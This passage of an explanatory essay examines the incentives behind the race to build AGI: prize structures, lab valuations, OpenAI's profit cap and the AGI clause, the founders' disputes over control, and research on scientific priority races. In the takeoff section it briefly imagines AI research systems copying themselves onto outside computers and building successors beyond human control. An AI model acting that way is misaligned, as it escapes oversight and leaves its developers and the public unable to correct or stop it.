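# The prize for building artificial general intelligence first, and how it drives a race

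## What a race to AGI is, and what a team weighs when it joins

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Several companies are trying to build it, and each wants to be first. The prize is the money, power, prestige and place in history that they expect the first team to gain and later teams to miss. Hurrying also has downsides, and much of the burden may fall on people who aren't in the race.

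### AGI, takeoff and the loss of control

An AGI could play chess, translate a contract, and learn a third job without being retrained for it, whereas today's chess programs can only play chess. Definitions differ on how capable an AGI must be. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they break down into ten abilities such as reasoning and memory. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set a higher standard, the level of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. According to *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, there is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. Two companies could therefore meet their own definitions in the same month and both claim to have won the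 race.

Evidence from ordinary work suggests that AGI is not here yet, though a few people think it is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top Epoch's index of general capability.

Takeoff is the period in which AI improves AI and capability climbs from human level to far above it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) defines it as starting with a model that automates machine learning engineering and ending with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. His illustrative takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. The first half of his capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three, because computing power keeps growing and better models speed up the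 research.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design successively better machines. Writers from Vernor Vinge to David Chalmers took up the idea over the next half century. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong asked how such an explosion would affect rivalry between states, and argued that a few months' advantage might be enough for dominance. They and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later published one of the first formal models of AI teams racing each other. By 2018 researchers were also studying the talk of a race itself. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) treated the risks of describing AI development as a race separately from the risks of an actual race.

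The first team's lead is the amount of time it is ahead of the second. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, so the American lead was four years. In Gan's takeoff, three months would be a large lead, because the second team would be only halfway up the scale when the leader reached the top.

How much a lead is worth depends on the prize structure, which is how the total reward is divided among the first team, the second and the rest. An election for a single seat is winner-take-all, so a candidate who loses by a hundred votes gets nothing. In the phone market, the second-largest maker can still be very rich. Much of the argument about AGI is over which of these it will resemble more.

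A takeoff is uncontrolled once no person or institution can steer or stop it. For example, if a company's research systems have copied themselves to computers it doesn't own and are still building their successors there, switching off the company's own machines would no longer stop them. The window is the time between the first AGI and the loss of control. If a team builds AGI in January and by September nobody can correct or stop its successors, the window was eight months.

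In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

### Who is racing

In December 2026 the front-runners are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta and xAI also competing. The lead changes quickly. On November 11, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's index. Two weeks later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark. Chinese developers, notably Zhipu and Moonshot, are some months behind. Mantell and Stewart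 (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones on cybersecurity by six or seven months in October.

AI already does a growing share of AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 agents in the company's research organization were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. A day of agent time isn't worth a day of a good researcher's, and OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as these counts. People still set the priorities. In OpenAI's figures from November, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models. Gan's timeline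 starts when machine learning engineering is automated, which hasn't happened yet, though OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### The sum a team faces

Suppose a team is deciding whether to speed up. Let *A* be what finishing first is worth to it, *B* what finishing second is worth, and *p* its chance of finishing first. Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe that its extra speed adds, and *L* what the team would lose in that catastrophe. Its expected payoff is then

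*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* − *qL*

If the team stays careful, *q* is zero but *p* is lower. Subtract the careful payoff from the hasty one and most of the terms cancel. Writing Δ*p* for the amount by which speed raises the chance of winning, hurrying pays when

Δ*p* × (*A* − *B*) > *qL*

The first prize matters here only for how much larger it is than the second. A hundred-billion-dollar prize gives a team no reason to hurry if the runner-up gets the same amount.

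Suppose first place is worth 100 to a team and second place 40. Hurrying raises the team's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, but adds a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe, which the team counts as a loss of 200. The expected gain from hurrying is 0.2 × (100 − 40), or 12, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 200, or 10, so the team hurries. If second place were worth 60, the expected gain would fall to 8 and the team would take its time, even though the danger would be the same.

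The rival makes the same calculation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated program. If both choose alike, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with a smaller probability, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the shared danger and takes the place of *qL*. Against a slow rival, accelerating is worthwhile when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*, which is the same condition as before. Against a fast rival, it is worthwhile whenever first place is worth more than second, because a country that holds back loses *c* anyway.

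With the invented numbers (*x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10), the team's payoffs look like this:

| | Rival stays careful | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Team stays careful | 70 | 48 |
| Team speeds up | 72 | 60 |

Each team gains by speeding up, whatever its rival does. Both therefore end at 60 when they could have had 70, and their odds of winning are no better than when they started. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* rises to 15, being careful becomes the best response to a careful rival, so both teams can stay careful. But speeding up is still the best response to a rival that speeds up, so each team has to trust the other to hold back.

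This result favors racing partly because Abraham and colleagues assume the same danger, *c*, whether one country accelerates or both do, so the second country to join adds none. In Gan's model, every lab's research adds to the danger. Joining a race already in progress therefore makes it more dangerous, and whether a team joins depends on how much.

*L* covers only what the team would lose, which may be a tiny part of what the world would lose. According to LessWrong's short entry on AI arms races, a group has an incentive to trade safety for speed if it gets the benefits of the AI it builds while everyone bears the risks. But *L* does include the prize, since no team can collect it after a catastrophe that destroys them all. A bigger first prize therefore increases both sides of the inequality.

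Nearly every dispute about the race is about one of these terms. *A* consists of wealth, power, prestige and scientific credit. *B* is what a runner-up can still sell, copy or defend, and a fast takeoff could shrink it. Δ*p* depends on how close the rivals are and how much time safety work takes, which is why teams are tempted to cut corners. *qL* represents the danger to everyone. A short window reduces both *A* and *B*, because it limits how long any team can enjoy what it has won. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every team at once, mainly affects Δ*p*, because no team loses ground if they all slow down together. Economists can estimate the terms, and experimenters can test whether people behave as the sum predicts.

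### Whether "race" is the right word

We can also use the inequality to see when there is a race. The reward has to depend on the order of arrival, or *A* − *B* is zero. There have to be rivals who could plausibly win, because a team that is certain to come first, or certain not to, can't improve its odds by hurrying. Speed also has to have a downside, or every team would go as fast as it could without regret.

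The trade-off between speed and safety is the easiest of these conditions to document. Safety research and capability research run on the same chips, so a lab that does more of one has less computing power for the other. Caution also takes time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after a security incident, while it hardened its research systems. In its charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, the company had already expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

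Whether the reward depends on finishing first is much less clear. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no finish line and that being ahead brings few lasting gains. One reason is that knowledge spreads to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that used the same approach successfully. Another reason is that customers can easily switch products. Arbel and Tokson consider one exception, AI that improves itself, which might turn a small lead into a lasting one. They doubt it would, because they expect research to run into diminishing returns and the supply of chips and electricity to eventually set the pace. Their case is strong for ordinary AI products,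 but for AGI it depends almost entirely on whether self-improving AI would make a lead last, which they give reasons to doubt but do not measure.

A supposed rival may not be racing. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay written with AGI in mind, gives two examples. American scientists built the atomic bomb believing they were racing Nazi Germany, which had decided in 1942 against a comparable program. In the late 1950s the United States rushed to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which had decided in 1958 against a build-up. The United States and China may be another case. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and a writer in The Wire China reaches a similar view about AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies promoted the story of a race with China,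 often as an argument against regulation. The American companies, though, are clearly racing one another, since they keep overtaking each other.

The fact that many teams are hurrying to build AGI doesn't prove that hurrying is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess doesn't make it a chess tournament. She compares AI to a set of cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can, without knowing whether treasure or soldiers are inside. If *qL* is large enough, a team that hurries is making a mistake by its own standards, however many others are hurrying too. One reader who replied to the paper thought this comparison made staying out look too safe, because the competitors all live in one city and are only dragging their horses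 into different districts.

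## Wealth and power as rewards for the first team

The people building AI have already received a good deal of money, although none of them has built AGI. Some of it comes from customers paying for products they use today. The rest comes from investors hoping to share in the rewards of AGI, which may never arrive.

### What a lab is worth before AGI exists

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). In November, Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (2026) reported annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, of $81 billion. The company's shares began trading on November 19. Its initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq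 trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic priced the shares at $83, and they closed their first day just above $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

Estimates of Anthropic's value vary. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* gives a figure above $1.4 trillion, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), published a week earlier, gives at most $1.02 trillion. The share price rose only a little in between, so the reporters probably counted different sets of shares. OpenAI, which isn't publicly traded yet, raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than the $1.4 trillion it first sought, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

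Anthropic's $1.4 trillion valuation is about 17 times its annual sales. Even if a quarter of those sales were profit, investors buying at that price would need nearly 70 years to earn their money back without growth, so they are mostly paying for growth that hasn't happened yet.

Shareholders can collect part of the prize before any lab wins it, because a lab's share price reflects its odds of winning. Ignoring catastrophe and interest, a lab is worth roughly *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* to its investors, where *p* is its chance of coming first and *A* and *B* are what first and second place are worth. For example, if investors think a lab has an even chance of being worth $3 trillion in first place or $1 trillion in second, they will pay $2 trillion for it now. If an impressive new model raises its chance of coming first to 60 percent, the lab's value rises by 0.1 × ($3 trillion − $1 trillion), or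 $200 billion, and a shareholder can take part of that gain by selling the next morning.

That gain is Δ*p* × (*A* − *B*), which is also what a team weighs when it decides whether to hurry. The shareholder collects it years early by selling to a buyer who takes over the risk. A lab therefore profits from looking like the probable winner even if it ends up losing, and anyone who has sold keeps the cash even if people later lose control of AI.

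Nobody knows how much of the $1.4 trillion is a bet on AGI. A company whose revenue grows twelvefold in a year could justify a high price just by selling coding tools. But after a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

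### Who gets the money

Employees of AI labs receive salaries and own shares, many of which they have sold. In 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of stock from current and former staff, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the Chinese news report *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (金融界, 2026). Staff had sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. Anthropic's employees could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026). Earlier in the year they had sold less than investors wanted to buy, possibly because some expected a higher price after the listing.

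Anthropic's founders also control the company. Wise (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO Live* that seven people, including Dario Amodei, hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share. Other shareholders can't outvote them, however much stock they buy. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust meant to keep the company to its public mission, but Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

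The labs' biggest investors are often their rivals. Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of Anthropic, and a group of technology companies that includes Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to put $26 billion into the listing, according to the Milwaukee Sun. In October 2025 Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake then worth $135 billion. The same percentage would be worth about $340 billion at November's price, but OpenAI has since issued new shares, which reduces the percentage held by every earlier shareholder.

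These cross-holdings weaken the incentive to be first. If Anthropic beats Google to AGI, Google's share of Anthropic becomes more valuable, so Google loses less by coming second than a company with no such stake would. Nvidia sells chips to several competitors and can do well whichever of them wins, so it has a much stronger interest in the race continuing than in who comes first.

Governments take part of the prize in tax. The United States would tax the profits of any American winner, so tax gives it little reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI but a strong reason to prefer either to a Chinese company. It also gets to use the technology. The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft lets OpenAI supply American national security agencies through any company's cloud, which their previous agreement restricted.

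### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once limited how much its investors could earn. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a company to raise money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion, and assigned everything above the cap to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019, *OpenAI LP*). OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. It also wrote that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

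Such a cap can remove an investor's financial reason to want OpenAI to hurry. Suppose an investor's stake would be worth $3 billion without the cap if OpenAI came first and $1.5 billion if it came second. With the cap, the investor gets $1 billion either way. The cap works less well if the runner-up earns little. If the stake were worth $200 million in second place, winning would still bring the investor an extra $800 million.

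According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, news outlets reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, but OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, the cap would double about every four years. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still oversees the company and received a 26 percent stake. It would have collected every dollar above the cap, but as an ordinary shareholder it gets about a quarter of each dollar, and the other shareholders, including investors and staff, get the rest.

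### Writing AGI into a contract

For several years, what Microsoft stood to gain from its investment in OpenAI depended on a legal definition of AGI. Its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, which the companies' 2019 contract defined as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the wording came out at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

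A judge would have trouble applying that definition. It doesn't settle which work counts as valuable, or whether a system outperforms humans if a human still has to check its output. The two companies also had opposing interests in how it was applied. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because it could then keep its best technology for itself, while Microsoft would have been best off with a system that stayed just short of AGI.

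Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced how the companies revised the terms.

| Agreement | How the companies would establish that AGI had arrived | What would follow for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system beats humans at most economically valuable work | Its commercial rights to the technology end |
| 2023 | OpenAI has systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum profit, about $100 billion | Its commercial rights to the technology end |
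| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts confirms it | Its share of OpenAI's revenue ends, as do its rights to confidential research methods; rights to models and products last through 2032 |
| April 2026 | Revenue payments no longer depend on technical progress | It receives payments through 2030, up to a total limit, and keeps a non-exclusive license through 2032 |

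Under the 2023 test, Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI had systems capable of earning its early investors everything the profit cap allowed. This protected those investors and gave accountants a figure to measure, but profit depends on the market as well as the technology. A lab might meet the test with a very popular chatbot that isn't AGI, or never meet it because it gave its AGI away.

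In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to let outsiders decide whether AGI had been achieved. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025) sets out the terms, which also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Microsoft could therefore compete with OpenAI while owning more than a quarter of it.

Six months later the companies stopped tying the payments to AGI. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) described them as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer had any effect. The change makes the arrival of AGI matter less to the two companies, but they can still profit from reaching it first, because investors and customers will reward a better system whether or not anyone certifies it as AGI.

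### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority large enough to dominate all rivals. A company that had one could ignore the courts and prevent competitors from starting, for example by disabling their data centers or building weapons nobody could defend against. This goes well beyond market dominance, since a company with 90 percent of its market still has to obey the courts and can still face new competitors.

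The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons in the late 1940s, but this gave it only a limited advantage. It had few bombs and didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. AGI could give its first owner a greater advantage if it improved itself so quickly that rivals could not close a lead of a few months.

The winning team might not keep this power. A government that understood what a lab had built could take it over. In a July 2017 email, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, sketched a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company to a "Government project", with question marks for the date. And if the team can't control its AI, the AI has the advantage instead.

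### What OpenAI's founders wrote about power

Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued his co-founders. Their dispute made public many of the founders' early emails, which are compiled in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk was especially worried about DeepMind, Google's AI lab. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

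By the following year, the founders were worried about one another. They had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and in the fall of 2017 they negotiated over who would run it. According to OpenAI's account, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he expected this to change quickly and proposed a large board on which he would eventually have about a quarter of the influence.

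On September 20, Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they had been careless about what success would mean. They wrote that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and saw no sense in a structure that would let Musk become the dictator instead. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough, and broke off the talks. He left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

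OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was defending itself against Musk, so the selection favors its side. Some passages are awkward for the other founders too. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the idea of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They had expected their shares to be good enough, so they hadn't pressed Musk about control. According to OpenAI, the founders came close to accepting his terms.

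In his lawsuit, Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back. He asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In May 2026 a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury therefore didn't decide whether the founders had broken a promise. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal.

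### How much another billion is worth

Economists often assume that the value of money to a person is logarithmic, which means that every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount of value. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion then adds no more than going from $10 million to $1 billion, because each step multiplies the fortune by 100:

log(100 billion) − log(1 billion) = log(1 billion) − log(10 million) = log(100)

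The larger step takes a hundred times as many dollars.

A founder's decision about whether to hurry can depend on how they value additional wealth. Suppose a founder will have $100 billion if the lab comes first and $40 billion if it comes second. Hurrying raises the chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, but adds a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves the founder with $10,000. Measured in dollars, hurrying is a good bet, since it raises the founder's expected fortune from $70 billion to about $78 billion. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in wealth counts as 1, the founder should not hurry, because the better odds of winning add only 0.08 while the chance of ruin subtracts 0.34. A founder who wanted only a comfortable life would have little reason to take risks to be first if second place also paid billions.

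For someone with a very expensive project to fund, the fortieth billion dollars may be worth as much as the first. According to OpenAI, Musk said during the 2017 negotiations that he didn't care about the shares personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

Most employees are much less rich than the founders, so money should matter more to them. The early emails suggest that money sways only some people. OpenAI's founding researchers took salaries of $275,000 plus some startup stock, although one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab. By January 2018, however, Brockman was writing that pay was almost the only reason OpenAI lost people. Pay may do more to draw people to the leading labs than to make them care which lab wins, because staff at the runner-up can get rich too.

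A person might tire of making money, but a company can divide each extra billion among thousands of shareholders, including pension funds, who will want the next billion about as much as the last. Labs also need revenue to stay in the race. Anthropic has made nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, according to The Straits Times, more than ten times its annualized revenue. Even if its founders lost all interest in getting richer, the company would have to keep growing quickly to meet those commitments.

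### Why power is different

Power doesn't necessarily lose its value in the same way, partly because control often has a threshold. Anthropic's founders have 50.1 percent of the votes. If they had 49.9 percent, the other shareholders could outvote them, so that last fifth of a percentage point is worth more than the ten points before it. Power is also relative, so two founders can't both gain power over each other, even though both can become ten times richer.

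Someone who wants nothing more for themselves can still strongly want to keep a rival from winning. This lowers *B*, the value of finishing second. Suppose a founder values first place at 100 and second place at 40, a gap of 60. If the founder believes that the rival would become a dictator, and values living under that dictatorship at −100, the gap grows to 200, although winning is worth no more than before. The founder's existing wealth does little to make second place better, since a dictator could take it.

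Nobody has measured how much each of these motives contributes. The 2017 negotiations, which failed over who would control AGI, are a small piece of evidence that control mattered most to the founders. Brockman and Sutskever offered to give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire if that would keep Musk, and Musk had said he didn't want the shares for himself.

A more charitable explanation is that founders race because they trust themselves more than their rivals. Altman's 2015 proposal fits this view. He wanted a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world, and suggested that the researchers' financial rewards shouldn't depend on what they built. In 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI wouldn't "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". The next year OpenAI wrote that it was willing to avoid a competitive race by merging with an organization that shared its values, even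 if investors got nothing.

These motives may be sincere, but they still make it valuable to be first. A founder who believes the world will be better off if their own lab builds AGI has to win to bring that about. *A* is then the future the founder would create and *B* is the future the rival would create, and the less the founder trusts the rival, the larger the gap between *A* and *B*. Every founder can reason this way at once, so every lab has a reason to hurry, even though at most one can be the most trustworthy. Musk distrusted Hassabis, while Brockman and Sutskever didn't want either man to have absolute control.

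A founder who cares about the world should accept less danger than one driven by ambition, because they count everyone's losses in a catastrophe and not only their own. They should also be content to lose to a rival they trust to be careful. There is little evidence on whether founders behave this way. In 2018 Musk suggested that OpenAI join Tesla, which he ran, and OpenAI's team refused. Both sides were willing to combine their efforts, but not under the other's control.

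People's motives for racing also affect what could slow them. A profit cap, or a windfall clause that commits a company to give away extreme profits, makes winning less attractive to people who want the money, but does little to slow a founder who is racing to keep a rival from controlling AGI.

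## Prestige and historical credit as rewards for the first team

A founder who has enough money and no wish for power might still want to be the first to build AGI. Fame for being first is harder to share than money, which a runner-up can also make. Most research on such rewards is about science, where people have fought for centuries over who was first.

### The priority rule

Under the priority rule, scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever made it first. Nobody can buy this credit. Buying the patent on a new engine, for example, doesn't make someone its inventor. The credit consists of other people's esteem, which they express by citing the work, awarding prizes or naming a theorem after its discoverer.

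In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists' property rights in their discoveries "become whittled down to just this one", the right to recognition. Scientists have to publish a result to get credit for it, and after that anyone can use it. The rule therefore gives them a reason to make knowledge public even though they can rarely sell it. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) call it an incentive scheme for disclosure.

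It also produces very unequal prizes. Dasgupta and David (1994) explained in *Toward a New Economics of Science* that a second team can't prove it would have succeeded without the first team's paper. If one lab publishes on Monday and another publishes the same result on Friday, the second may have worked on it for five years or copied it in four days, so giving both labs equal credit would sometimes reward copying.

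The philosopher Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that a second discovery of the same fact earns little credit because it adds little to what society knows. He argues that rewarding researchers this way spreads them across projects to society's benefit. That reasoning is less convincing for a discovery that becomes more dangerous when people hurry.

Contests over priority can be bitter. When Robert Gallo and Luc Montagnier fought over who had discovered HIV, two national governments had to step in. Merton (1968), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, noted that James Watson's memoir about the structure of DNA describes a champion rival to defeat and Watson's open ambition to win the Nobel Prize.

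### What the second team loses

Economists usually assumed that races for scientific priority were winner-take-all, but they had little evidence. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the rewards in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Two teams that work out the shape of the same protein have made essentially the same discovery, so their rewards are easy to compare.

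Journals require authors to deposit each protein structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps it hidden until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein looked for cases in which two or more teams had deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein before any of them could see a rival's. The losers had therefore finished independently, and would probably have been first if the winner hadn't existed. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

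In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. Irvine caught up and deposited its structure a week earlier than Leiden. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39.

Hill and Stein found that when two teams raced to publish the same finding, the losing paper was on average nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals and received 21 percent fewer citations. The winner got 56 percent of the two papers' combined citations. Team quality alone seems unlikely to explain the gap, because the results of races were hard to predict and winners also did better when both teams had similar reputations.

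Losing made scientists about 6 percent less likely to be depositing structures five years later, and their later work received 20 percent fewer citations. For newcomers, the drop in citations was 34 percent.

The gap in citations also depended on how far ahead the winner was. Papers released within a month of each other received about the same number, whereas a paper eight months behind received about half as many as the winner's. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one got 65 percent of their combined citations, but an obscure lab that beat a well-known one got only 46 percent. By the same logic, a little-known company that built AGI a few weeks before OpenAI might struggle to get most of the credit.

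### What scientists think they would lose

Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, asking them to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and then that a rival had beaten them to publication in *Science*. The table compares their average answers with the actual outcomes in all the races and in those most like the imagined one.

| | Scientists' estimate | All races | Most similar races |
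|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance that the losing team still publishes | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The scientists were too pessimistic on every count. Their estimated chance of losing, multiplied by the citations they thought were at stake, gave an expected loss of about 16 citations for every 100 the winner would get. In the most similar races, the actual figure was about 1. Hill and Stein suggest that some respondents were thinking of looser kinds of overlap than two teams solving the same protein. That might explain why they expected to lose so often, but it's a less natural explanation for why they expected losing to be so bad.

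A team deciding whether to hurry must rely on its beliefs about what first and second place are worth. Suppose the winner gets 100 citations and second place gets 79. A biologist who expects second place to get only 41 sees a gap of 59 instead of 21. By the inequality for when hurrying is worthwhile, that biologist would accept nearly three times as much danger for the same improvement in the odds. Teams can therefore act as if the winner takes all even if the rewards are close to even.

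Citations may understate how unequal fame is. The editors of *PLoS Biology*, which considers papers from losing teams, compare those teams to the second group to climb Everest. The second ascent, by a Swiss team in 1956, was a great achievement, but few people can name the climbers. A founder who wants a place in history may care more about being remembered by name than about citations.

### How competition lowers quality

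Darwin complained that naming each species after the first person to describe it put "a premium on hasty and careless work". In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested the same idea on proteins. They could measure quality without relying on opinion because the Protein Data Bank scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. They estimated how promising each protein was from what scientists knew beforehand, such as its type and how many papers had discussed it.

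Very promising proteins, at the 90th percentile, were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than unpromising ones, at the 10th. Scientists finished work on the promising proteins more than two months sooner, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower, which is a large difference.

Competition is probably part of the reason that work on promising proteins is worse, though these proteins might also be harder to solve. To check, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job is to map a wide variety of structures and who care less about publishing first. Only about a fifth of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than four fifths of everyone else's. These groups' work also got worse on promising proteins, but by less than everyone else's, which difficulty alone would not explain.

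Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They randomly told some that a rival was probably working on it and others that nobody was. Those told of a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, with the larger cuts, of 5 to 10 percent, in repeating key experiments and running extra ones. These are answers about an imaginary project, and people may not behave as they say they would. But because the two groups differed only in what they believed about a rival, that belief explains the six-month difference in their plans. When Hill and Stein put the same questions to 8,237 researchers across ten fields, competition shortened the planned time in every field.

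A laboratory game gave a similar result. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (2019), players who could be beaten by a faster rival gathered less information before guessing, and their guesses were less accurate. There was no clear sign that competition made them work harder.

Later teams recovered about three quarters of the quality that biologists lost by rushing, but they usually had to start almost from scratch. On average, the best version of a structure appeared four years after the first. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

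### From proteins to AI companies

Hill and Stein's model suggests that other fields will see rushed work only if researchers agree on which projects are promising, losing is costly, and quality depends more on steady effort than on lucky breakthroughs. The race to AGI seems to meet the first two conditions, since the leading companies share a goal and expect the winner to gain a lot. The third holds for much safety work, because a company that cuts a month of testing has a less thoroughly tested model, however talented its staff.

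The effects may differ in size for AI companies. Structural biologists mostly work at universities and can't patent the shape of a protein, so they compete largely for credit. AI companies also compete for customers and control, and they could lose much more than 21 percent by finishing second.

The nearly even split of credit may also depend on the Protein Data Bank, whose dates show that the losing team finished independently. Dasgupta and David said second teams usually lack such proof. Nobody keeps a similar archive of unreleased AI models. A hurried AGI might also do a great deal of harm before anyone could build a better one, whereas a poor protein structure does little harm before someone replaces it.

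Nobody has given Hill and Stein's survey to the heads of AI labs, so it isn't clear whether they also exaggerate what they would lose by coming second. But in September 2026 one lab acted quickly on a rumor that a rival had got there first.

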